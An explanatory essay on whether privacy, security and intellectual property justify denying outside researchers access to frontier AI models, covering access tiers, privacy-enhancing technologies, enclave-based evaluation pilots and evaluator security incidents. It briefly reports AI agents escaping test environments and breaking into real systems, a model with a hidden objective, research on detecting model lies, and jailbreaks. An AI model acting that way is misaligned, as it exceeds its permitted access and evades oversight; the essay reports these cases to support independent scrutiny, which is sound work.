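# Whether privacy, security and intellectual property still justify refusing outside researchers access to AI models

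## What outside researchers ask for and why they are refused

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, on computers they control. Anyone can type questions to one of these models and get answers, and businesses can do so automatically through an application programming interface (API). Very few people outside the company can examine the model's internal workings, read the records of its training or see what its users tell it. Outside researchers want this access so they can check what developers claim about the models' safety. They are people who study an AI system but do not work for its developer, such as academics, staff of non-profit testing groups, contract auditors and staff of government institutes. Developers have long refused them access, or given them only a little, citing users' privacy,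 security and intellectual property.

How strongly privacy, security and intellectual property justify a refusal depends on what the researcher asks for. A request for users' chat logs carries quite different risks from a request for another week of testing.

### What researchers ask to see

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safety filters. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training.

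Black-box access allows a researcher only to send a model inputs and read its outputs. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) surveyed published safety research, interviewed researchers, and found that much of the evaluation work of the time required only sampling a model's answers, preferably from a copy with some extra training for the task. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help a user plan a poisoning can learn a lot by asking it many times and in many ways. But nobody can try every possible prompt, so the result depends on how well the evaluator chooses prompts, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

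White-box access lets a researcher inspect the weights, or run computations on them and on the model's internal activity as it produces an answer. One question that calls for it is whether a model pursues an aim that its answers do not reveal. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an experiment with a model that had a hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found the objective, and a team with only API access did not. (Since the first team had the training data as well, the experiment does not show what the weights alone were worth.)

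Charnock and colleagues put a middle tier, grey-box access, between the two. It includes the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, which let a researcher estimate how often a rare bad answer would occur without waiting for one. It also includes fine-tuning, or training the model further on the researcher's own data, which gives a better idea of the worst the model could do.

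More access does not always produce a better audit, though. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much access they had to the target model's internals. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. In detecting lies by four language models, access to a single hidden layer accounted for most of the improvement, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie the auditor had not been trained on. The classifiers were tiny and the largest language model had 72 billion parameters, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models. Still, the results suggest a possible compromise in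 which a developer that will not open a model's internals offers more queries instead.

Some researchers ask for checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, so they can find out when a bad habit arose. In one recent incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) traces the incident to a point so early in development that no test of the final checkpoint could have caught it. Apollo Research is an evaluation group that wants earlier access, so it has a stake in the argument, but its point about timing does not depend on that stake.

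With user logs, researchers can study what happens after a model's release, such as whether people who come to a chatbot in a crisis get safe replies. With training records, they can check whether a model learned from illegal or dangerous material. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) note in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, that audits of LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train several models, found child sexual abuse material. Outsiders cannot run the same audit on a closed developer's data.

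Outside researchers also need to read a company's procedures and talk to its staff, because they can't answer some of the questions that Apollo Research considers most important from a model's weights. These include whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use of a model and what employees do when a model behaves in a worrying way.

Outside researchers also ask for enough time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can run the tests they already have but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed.

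### The three grounds of refusal

Privacy is the easiest of the three reasons to understand, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers and do not expect a stranger to read it. Developers log these conversations, partly to catch misuse. Harrington and Vermeulen, who agreed that any sharing would have to respect users' strong expectation of privacy, found in 2024 that the developers they examined did not share even general usage trends. Privacy concerns apply fully to logs but much less to a researcher who wants to watch a model's internal activity while it answers the researcher's own prompts, although a model can sometimes repeat personal details from its training data.

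The most serious security risk is theft of the model's weights, because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Evaluations can also expose dangerous knowledge. The transcript of a biological weapons test may name particular pathogens, and a study of a safety filter may show readers how to get past it. Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. But Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator using that version to help carry out a cyberattack. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that safeguards from other industries would mostly deal with the risk.

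Finally, intellectual property here means information a competitor would want. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. A record of how a company filtered its data, or how much computing power it used for each stage of training, could save a rival months of trial and error. Such information can also leak indirectly. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture using only the word probabilities that an API returned. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

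A developer can cite either intellectual property or security when it refuses white-box access, because stolen weights are both a loss of property and a danger to the public. The distinction matters because protecting weights from a competitor requires different precautions than protecting them from a terrorist.

Privacy, security and intellectual property do not account for every refusal. Harrington and Vermeulen attribute the secrecy around training data to legal and reputational risk as well as competition. Several developers were facing copyright lawsuits, and illegal content in a dataset could expose its owner to prosecution. They also cite reports that companies hesitated to give the UK government's testing institute models before release because other countries might then demand the same. Supervising outside researchers takes staff time, and long tests can delay a launch. Technology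 that protected secrets perfectly would not remove any of these reasons, nor would it reassure a company that worries about what researchers will find.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both developers and evaluators need privacy, and that existing methods protect evaluators less well. For example, a government that tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons may not want the company to see the questions.

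### Who gets in

In 2024, developers mostly chose which outside researchers got access to their models. Harrington and Vermeulen studied six developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection) and called them gatekeepers, free to favour research that matched their own priorities or did not threaten their business. Some invited outside experts to test models before release, mainly for risks the company had already identified, such as biosecurity. Much of the remaining outside research used the commercial API or the public chatbot, and four of the six developers let researchers apply for subsidised use. Researchers could lose even this access, because someone testing a model for harmful answers looks just like a user who wants them, and several developers had suspended accounts over such work.

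Since then a small group of outsiders has gained much deeper access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of government testing that began in November 2023. In *strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says it has given independent testers early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR, a non-profit evaluator, use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed four organisations it had admitted: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. People who work inside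 a developer on these terms are called embedded evaluators.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. The visits are short. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its stay as six weeks. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach had even tighter terms. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report.

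Less has changed for everyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outside access depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to a black-box API, and that access to model internals, source code and training data is still rare. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that even Apollo Research, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack enough time and model access for rigorous testing. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues still contrasted a small set of embedded evaluators who see a great deal with a large body of outside auditors who are more independent but see little. Most academics are in the second group.

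This pattern is evidence against treating privacy, security and intellectual property as absolute grounds for refusal. Developers already show some of their secrets to people they have chosen and bound by contract. They refuse access to people they have not chosen, or on terms they have not set, and any justification for that refusal has to be based on the extra risk those people bring.

### Computing on what one cannot see

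Sharing information usually means losing control of it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, divides this difficulty into separate problems, two of which matter most here. The copy problem is that a person who receives a file can pass it on. The bundling problem is that the fact someone needs comes attached to facts they do not need, as when a customer proves their age to a barman with a driving licence that also shows their height and eye colour.

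Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let someone compute on data, or learn something from it, without seeing it. In the simplest arrangement, a researcher writes a program that runs where the data is stored, and receives only the result. Stronger versions use cryptography or special hardware so that neither side has to trust the other's account of what happened. For example, a researcher might learn what share of a million conversations contained medical advice without reading any of them.

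Such an arrangement has to protect both input privacy, which means that nobody can read the data while the computation uses it, and output privacy, which means that nobody can work backwards from the result to the data. Bluemke and colleagues compare input privacy to the envelope around a letter and output privacy to leaving sensitive details out of the letter. Encryption methods and sealed areas of a processor provide input privacy. The main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds measured random noise to a result so that it reveals almost nothing about any one person's data.

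A system can have input privacy without output privacy. Suppose a researcher's program runs on chat logs that no human ever sees, and reports that exactly one user in a certain village asked about HIV treatment. The logs stayed hidden, but the report still exposed the user's secret. Similarly, a sealed processor could hide a model's weights completely while the word probabilities it returned revealed the model's architecture. Adding the usual kind of noise is of limited help there, because it hides one person's contribution to a large total, and a company's training method is not one record among many.

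*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) argues that these technologies are now mature enough that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer "conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers access. Anthropic's version of the developers' position is that some information would help malicious actors or competitors if it became public, so developers should show it to qualified evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions. Apollo Research holds that tests of a nearly finished model miss too much, and that meaningful scrutiny needs outside researchers working within the company with the same access as its employees.

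## The case that privacy technology has removed the grounds for refusal

Beers and Toner made their argument in February 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University. It has four steps:

1. AI systems now shape the lives of billions of people, so the public has a strong interest in independent outsiders examining them.
2. The owners' concerns about privacy, security and intellectual property are legitimate.
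3. Privacy-enhancing technologies now let a researcher get the answer to a question without learning anything else about the owner's system, and two pilot projects have shown this working in practice.
4. Owners can therefore no longer use these concerns as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access.

Proponents argue that policymakers can now concentrate on laws that protect researchers from reprisals and support projects that a model's owner would rather decline.

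Beers and Toner think privacy is no longer a "conclusive" excuse, meaning that a developer can no longer refuse a request for chat logs just by citing "user privacy". Their view still allows a developer to turn down a particular request on privacy grounds, for instance because no existing tool would protect the data involved, but the developer would have to explain why the tools fall short.

OpenMined, the non-profit that built the software for both pilots, makes a stronger claim than Beers and Toner. In *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, an entry in the UK government's catalogue of AI assurance techniques, it calls privacy, security and intellectual property "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. A single important study that the tools could not support would refute OpenMined's claim but not Beers and Toner's.

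Nearly all of Beers and Toner's evidence comes from OpenMined, which CSET has funded through a grants programme that Toner directs. This is a reason to check what the pilots involved before accepting the third step.

### Judging the question instead of the researcher

OpenMined had been making a similar case for about two years. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president, asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenMined argued in its response that governments did not have to choose between full access and none, because an auditor could get answers to specific questions without seeing the underlying data or the model's weights. According to OpenMined, the NTIA's March 2024 report cited this idea as a way to "balance access with security" and to make audits cheaper.

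Andrew Trask, OpenMined's founder, gave a fuller version of the argument in a *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Trask argued that companies have little to fear from the answer to an appropriate research question, and that the danger is in what else the researcher sees while getting it, which Trask called "collateral information leakage". A guard who searches bags for drugs by hand sees everything people are carrying, while a sniffer dog reveals only whether there are drugs. If privacy-enhancing technologies can likewise show AI researchers only the answer, a company can simply ask "Should this question be answered?" without having to decide whether it trusts the researcher.

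Trask's main example was whether an AI system harms its users' mental health. The company holds the records of what the system did, institutions such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hold the health records, and neither set can safely leave the place where it is held. Trask wrote that, with the right combination of techniques, a researcher at home in New York could run one computation across both sets without seeing either.

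This example fits the argument well because its question is about a large group of people. Trask claimed only that researchers could answer almost any *statistical* question about an AI system and its effects on groups of users, and assumed that safety research is mostly about such effects. But much research on frontier models is about the model itself. An evaluator who looks for a hidden aim in a model's internal activity is studying what the developer wants to protect.

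*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* defines a privacy problem as an overlap between what one side wants to keep private and what the other side needs. Developers may want to hide a model's weights, architecture, training methods, sampling methods and safeguard design. Evaluators sometimes need to know these things, for example to work out why a model misbehaves. Stopping collateral leakage protects everything outside the overlap. Inside the overlap, evaluators can sometimes use a computed answer instead of the secret itself. But a tool that hides everything else doesn't help an evaluator who has to know how the developer trained the model.

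Trask admitted that differential privacy struggles to hide individuals on a platform with few users, and that in 2023 hardly anyone had deployed the technology, which still needed work to be robust. Trask's list of companies' worries was also longer than Beers and Toner's, and included legal risk, public relations and cost.

### How PySyft works

OpenMined designed PySyft, a free Python library, to avoid the drawbacks of three older kinds of audit. An auditor who takes a copy of a model needs a lot of computing power, and the copy may come to differ from the version in use. Auditing at the company restricts who can do the work and when. An API built by the company supports only the kinds of audit it chose to allow. With PySyft, the company loads its private data onto a server in its own cloud account, and the researcher sends code to that server.

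A demonstration with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, shows each step. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, an outside evaluator wanted to find out whether a non-public training dataset contained information about certain biological agents. EleutherAI held the dataset, which had over 200,000 documents. The organisers chose fairly harmless agents (the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and the respiratory virus RSV) to stand in for dangerous ones.

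The evaluator began with mock data, which had the same structure as the real documents but invented contents. After writing a search program and testing it on the mock data, the evaluator submitted the code to EleutherAI. In PySyft, the owner of the data then reads the code and can approve it, refuse it or ask for changes. Once EleutherAI had approved it, the server ran the program on the real documents and flagged about 60 of them. EleutherAI's staff looked through the results and released a summary, without the evaluator ever seeing the real documents.

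The search worked well for *subtilis*, where 79% of the documents it flagged were relevant and it found 79% of the relevant ones. For RSV, only 11% of the flagged documents were relevant, and the search found 60% of the relevant ones. For influenza, the figures were 21% and 57%. OpenMined could calculate these figures because it knew which documents were relevant. A researcher searching a developer's real training data would not know this, and could not read the flagged documents to see what had gone wrong. OpenMined concluded that evaluators should measure how well a method works before they run it on hidden data, and suggested that owners might release small samples for checking. Working blind therefore limits researchers even when the software works as intended, especially in exploratory work, where they do not yet know what to search for.

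The demonstration also shows that much of the protection comes from people. The researcher may submit any Python code, and someone at the company has to notice if it would reveal too much.

### Video recommendations at Dailymotion

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The leaders of New Zealand and France responded by founding the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, online companies and civil society groups that works against extremist content. Its members promised to review whether recommendation algorithms steer people towards such content, but could not agree on how to let outsiders study the companies' data. In 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced a project in which OpenMined would build tools for such study. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to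 OpenMined.

By the end of the first phase in November 2023, four outside researchers had used PySyft to study logs of user interactions at LinkedIn and at Dailymotion, a French video platform. One of them gathered basic statistics that the others could build on. Dailymotion's dataset matched each video's title, tags and identification number with a measure of how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm amplified suggestive videos, and sent their code with an explanation of their method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. Beers and Toner report that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

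OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, and that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. The researchers also studied how LinkedIn distributes job postings across industries.

PySyft applied differential privacy to the answers. Each answer could still reveal a tiny amount about individuals, so each company set a "privacy budget", a cap on how much all the answers together could reveal. PySyft enforced this cap automatically. Because the researchers never saw anyone's records, they did not have to accept legal liability for them. Beers and Toner say that Dailymotion and the researchers also avoided an extensive legal review.

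This is good evidence on privacy, because outsiders used real companies' logs, which held personal information about real users, to learn something the companies had not published. It is weaker evidence on intellectual property, because the researchers studied a table of what the algorithm had done, not the algorithm itself. The project also achieved less than its founders had hoped, since they wanted to learn about extremist content and none of the findings that OpenMined reports concerns it. OpenMined also warned, in its entry in the government catalogue, that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

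### A rehearsal with GPT-2

Beers and Toner's other case is closer to the dispute over frontier models. In 2024 OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to try out a test in which the institute keeps its biology questions secret and Anthropic keeps its model weights secret.

OpenMined brought the model and the questions together in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading its contents. The hardware also signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program the enclave is running. Each organisation put its material and a mock version of it on its own servers. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions, and staff at both organisations read and approved the code. The model and the questions then travelled in encrypted form to the enclave, which consisted of an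 Nvidia H100 graphics processor and its host machine in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the approved code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

Beers and Toner say the run took under two hours. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, written by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues on the staff of the three organisations, gives more exact figures. Writing and approving the test and getting its results took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call together. Of that, moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run, and the write-up presents this as its main finding. It reports a slowdown of less than 5% from the enclave hardware itself.

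The model in the enclave was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and anyone can download. The questions were five rows from CAMEL Biology, a public dataset. Neither side would therefore have lost anything if the enclave had leaked, and Anthropic did not have to decide whether to trust the enclave with Claude's weights. Beers and Toner acknowledge this and call the exercise a trial run for a case with higher stakes.

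The rehearsal did not protect every secret. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which did no harm with GPT-2 but would matter to a company with a better design than its rivals. *Ensuring mutual privacy* cites an estimate that improved algorithms, including new architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, though not the questions, so an institute could not have hidden its methods.

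### Whether the conclusion followed in 2025

Beers and Toner would probably reply, as they argue in their article, that running the largest models this way will take "significant engineering work" but "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed". They have a point, because the encryption in an enclave works the same way whatever numbers it protects, so in principle GPT-2 is as good a test of it as a secret model.

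But Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, who ran the trial, listed problems that they thought still needed research. Their write-up appeared in November 2024, three months before the article. One problem was how to let a researcher propose a test without learning the model's architecture. Another was that a large model has to run on many processors, which constantly exchange messages. The timing of those messages could reveal information about the model even if nobody can read them. They wrote that this "must be researched and addressed", but they could not study it with a model as small as GPT-2. Beers and Toner cite the write-up, so their claim that only engineering remained was stronger than their source supported.

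The pilots also protected researchers less well than they protected owners. At Dailymotion, the researchers had to trust that the company had loaded complete and accurate data. After the EleutherAI demonstration, OpenMined said future work should include a way to confirm that an evaluation had run as specified on the promised data. The attestation in the GPT-2 trial could prove which code had run, but a company could still put one model in the enclave and sell another. Beers and Toner hope that later versions will stop owners from deleting logs or swapping models. These gaps don't give developers a reason to refuse access, but they make the access less useful.

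Every company in these pilots had agreed to take part and could reject any question, so the pilots cannot show what would satisfy a company that did not want to be studied.

In February 2025, the argument was much stronger for logs than for models. Two platforms had let outsiders compute on real users' data with a mathematical limit on what the results could reveal. A chatbot company that refused every request for statistics about its users' conversations on privacy grounds would have had to explain why it could not do what LinkedIn had done. For model weights, the method had shown promise but had been tested only on a public model, and a developer could reasonably have said it would wait until someone had tried it on a model with valuable weights.

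### Deployments since the article

Most of OpenMined's other projects have involved datasets. Beers and Toner mention joint analyses by the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy, and a test programme for researchers who want to study Reddit in bulk. OpenMined has since listed work with the United Nations on data from statistics agencies and a study of why students stay in education. These projects show that institutions will use the software on records they care about, but they provide little evidence about AI models. The Christchurch Call project has grown slowly. In 2025, the Paris Peace Forum's *a technical solution for algo transparency* still described a global research network as something the participants would like to build.

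OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* conceded that the GPT-2 trial "did not accomplish the central milestone" of having two organisations protect material that was actually confidential. A test with a valuable model came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, inside an enclave. AVERI, a non-profit institute for evaluating AI, ran one set of tests with questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

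*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), describes the set-up. MLCommons supplied prompts from a reserve that no model had processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google sent the model's weights to an enclave with a single H100 processor on its own cloud. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its own staff graded. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and AVERI could not see the weights.

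The design also addresses how each side can approve code that the other wants to keep partly secret, a problem the GPT-2 trial had left open. A company may black out parts of its code if the enclave can guarantee that those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, even without knowing what it does. Google could not fully meet this condition. Some of Gemini's code relied on proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it or check it against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation and also had to rely on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation.

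These pilots considerably strengthen Beers and Toner's case. A leading developer has put a commercial model into an enclave for an outside test. Isaac and colleagues write that previously either evaluators had to hand over their questions or developers had to hand over their weights, and that double-blind tests "eliminate this compromise". Google, at least, will find it harder to say that such tests cannot be done.

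But the pilots do not show that Google has given outside researchers more access to its models. AVERI sent prompts and read answers, as any paying customer can through the API. The enclave kept the questions secret from Google so that they could not end up in a later model's training data and spoil the benchmark. This makes test results easier to believe, but Beers and Toner set out to solve a different problem, because developers do not usually cite trade secrets as a reason to stop people from asking their models questions.

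Flash Lite was also the small, cheap member of a 2025 model family, and it fitted on one processor. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that frontier models now need clusters of many processors, and they name such clusters and software to hide a model's architecture as their next steps. The 2024 write-up had listed both as research problems. They also report that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing speed. Beers and Toner had hoped the technology would reduce this kind of work, as it apparently did at Dailymotion. The first test with a valuable model still needed lawyers, but the technology may reduce this work once companies have standard contracts and have reviewed the same software several times.

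Organisations other than OpenMined have used enclaves. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention that MLCommons has used its MedPerf platform to test encrypted medical imaging models in Google's cloud. MedPerf lets researchers evaluate models on medical data that never leaves the institution holding it.

Work by the think tank Pour Demain comes closer to what safety researchers have asked for. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, reports that Pour Demain used its product to run vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for studying a model's internal activity. The proposed design would let an auditor record that activity, alter it to see how the model's behaviour changes, and trace how each part of an input affects the output, without taking the weights away. Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33 to 38%, far more than the 5% or less that OpenMined quotes for the enclave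 hardware alone. An overhead of that size would make an audit about a third longer, which is inconvenient but hardly a reason for a developer to refuse it.

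## The developers' case: theft, misuse and competition

Google has shown that a developer can let outsiders test a commercial model without handing over its weights. Developers who refuse deeper access have other worries, some of which justify a refusal much better than others. An evaluator's computers may be easier for thieves to break into than the developer's. Tests of dangerous abilities can produce material that criminals would want. An outside researcher who learns how a company trains its models could also take that knowledge to a job with a rival.

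### Every evaluator is another target

Once a developer gives an outside group a password, its protection against theft also depends on that group's security. Even if the developer has spent heavily on guarding its own computers, a sensible thief will attack the group instead if its security is weaker.

METR's experience in 2026 shows that the worry is realistic. In August METR (2026) described two security incidents. The first began in March, when one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had used AI to write an app for managing the agents, and a flaw in the app silently switched off the login check, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for the API key it used to reach a developer's models. Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model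 time, which the developer had given METR for free.

The key opened only models that anyone can pay to use, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. The reasons METR took so long to notice are more worrying, because the same delay could have happened with a key to something secret. METR's tests normally use so much computing power that another heavy user did not stand out. Nobody was paying the bill, and that kind of key could not be given a spending limit.

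In May hackers began a longer campaign against METR. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for a way into frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried passwords leaked from other sites and sent phishing messages to staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through a public website. The database was supposed to hold only results from public models, but it also held some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR took the page offline and paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same spot in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. It believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

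METR keeps sensitive material behind internal barriers and employs outside security consultants, which is more care than most small organisations would take. But it is also an unusually attractive target, because it has had access to four leading developers' internal models and, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), to non-public information such as how the companies themselves use those models. A thief who broke into the best-protected part of METR's systems might learn several rivals' secrets at once.

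Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe how such a theft might happen. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support and advice from 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. They order attacks by the depth of access and skill they require. The easiest exploit operational failures, such as a file left in an open folder or an account that still works after a contract ends. Jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety training, come next. The hardest attacks include copying the model, learning enough to rebuild it, and secretly altering it. An attacker may begin with an easy attack and work up to harder ones, so a leaked password can put more at risk than the minor account it opens.

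They also rate seven kinds of access against each risk. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. They rate the ability to read a model's internals high for theft and for accidental leaks. Access to training data, which in their scheme includes the company's methods, rates high for helping a rival rebuild the model. The ability to send prompts rates medium for theft but high for jailbreaks. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's weights the most dangerous kind of access, because an attacker could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user.

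These ratings are expert judgements about how much each kind of access would help an attacker, and do not measure how often attacks succeed. Most of the real cases in the RUSI report did not involve evaluators, and refusing access to outside researchers would not have prevented two of them. In one, US prosecutors charged an insider, a former Google employee, with stealing information about the company's AI data centres. In the other, a contractor that helped Anthropic with fine-tuning left a folder of guidance open to the public.

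One model did leak after its developer gave researchers access. In February 2023 Meta sent LLaMA to approved outsiders, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This was possible because Meta had let copies leave its control.

A researcher who works through an API, or on the developer's own machines, never receives a copy of the model. METR's team at Anthropic uses company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The RUSI report recommends secure enclaves, systems that prevent users from exporting files, and accounts that expire automatically.

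Even if a model's weights stay on the developer's servers, a researcher allowed to run any code there could extract them a piece at a time. The developer therefore has to limit how much data leaves, which is easier because frontier models are so large. If a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, and the researcher may take away one gigabyte of results a day, copying the whole model would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years, and someone ought to notice before then. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to refuse to send researchers a copy of a model, but a poor reason to refuse to let them run computations on the developer's copy.

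The security risk is a better reason to protect keys and transcripts, which remote evaluators keep on their own systems, than to refuse access. METR has hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. Hurel and colleagues propose that every evaluator pass a security assessment before getting access. That seems reasonable, although many university groups would struggle to pass one without help.

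The risk of theft can also be an argument for giving evaluators more access. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) quotes a comment from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, that auditors should be able to do whatever someone who stole the model could do. A thief could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so tests with the safeguards in place would underestimate the danger. If a developer thinks theft is likely enough to justify keeping researchers out, it also has a strong reason to find out how much harm a stolen copy could do.

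### Testing a model with its safeguards off

Evaluators ask for helpful-only models, which do not refuse harmful requests and would help a terrorist just as readily. Even an honest evaluator's results can be dangerous if they leak. Hurel and colleagues point out that such results reveal known weaknesses, and that a company's own account of the attacks it expects could help an attacker choose targets.

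A model can cause harm while it is being tested. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. It paused external cybersecurity testing and resumed it with new safety controls by the end of August, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). Vetting testers does not prevent this kind of accident, which can also happen when a developer's own staff run the test. The remedy is to isolate the test properly, whoever runs it. Anthropic's decision to resume external testing suggests it reached a similar view.

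The usual reply to concerns about deliberate misuse is that developers can check who the evaluators are. NTIA recommended in 2024 that developers vet researchers before giving them certain kinds of access, and monitor and limit what they do. The RUSI report adds session logging, short periods of access and a duty to tell the developer about any dangerous ability within a set number of hours. Someone seeking help to poison people would have to get past all these controls, and might get the same help more easily from a jailbroken public model or an open one whose safeguards anyone can remove. This reply is weaker when the model being tested is far more capable than anything the public can use, as is often the case before a release.

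Developers already let some outsiders test models without their normal safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested 30 models over two years, according to the RUSI report. METR lists keys to models without safeguards among the sensitive credentials it has to protect. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to giving outside evaluators versions without safety measures where appropriate. This makes it hard to argue that nobody outside a company can safely test an unguarded model. A developer can still say that a particular applicant has not shown the necessary competence or security, and for the most dangerous tests this will sometimes be true.

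In the autumn of 2026, even the British government's AI Security Institute had its access to models put in doubt. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Later that month, the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, "because they're American companies", as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its access to models before release, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Because the White House's stated reason was the companies' nationality, neither better vetting nor technology for hiding weights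 would have helped.

### What a rival could learn

When Anthropic removed material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Rivals can gain from a model's outputs as well as from its developer's methods, and the two should be considered separately because different people have access to each.

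Distillation, the main way to gain from a model's outputs, means using them to train a weaker model, called the student. The student learns to imitate the stronger model's answers, so its developer avoids much of the cost of finding out how to produce them. The student learns more from each question if it also gets the probabilities the stronger model gave to other possible words, because these show which words the model nearly chose, which an ordinary answer does not.

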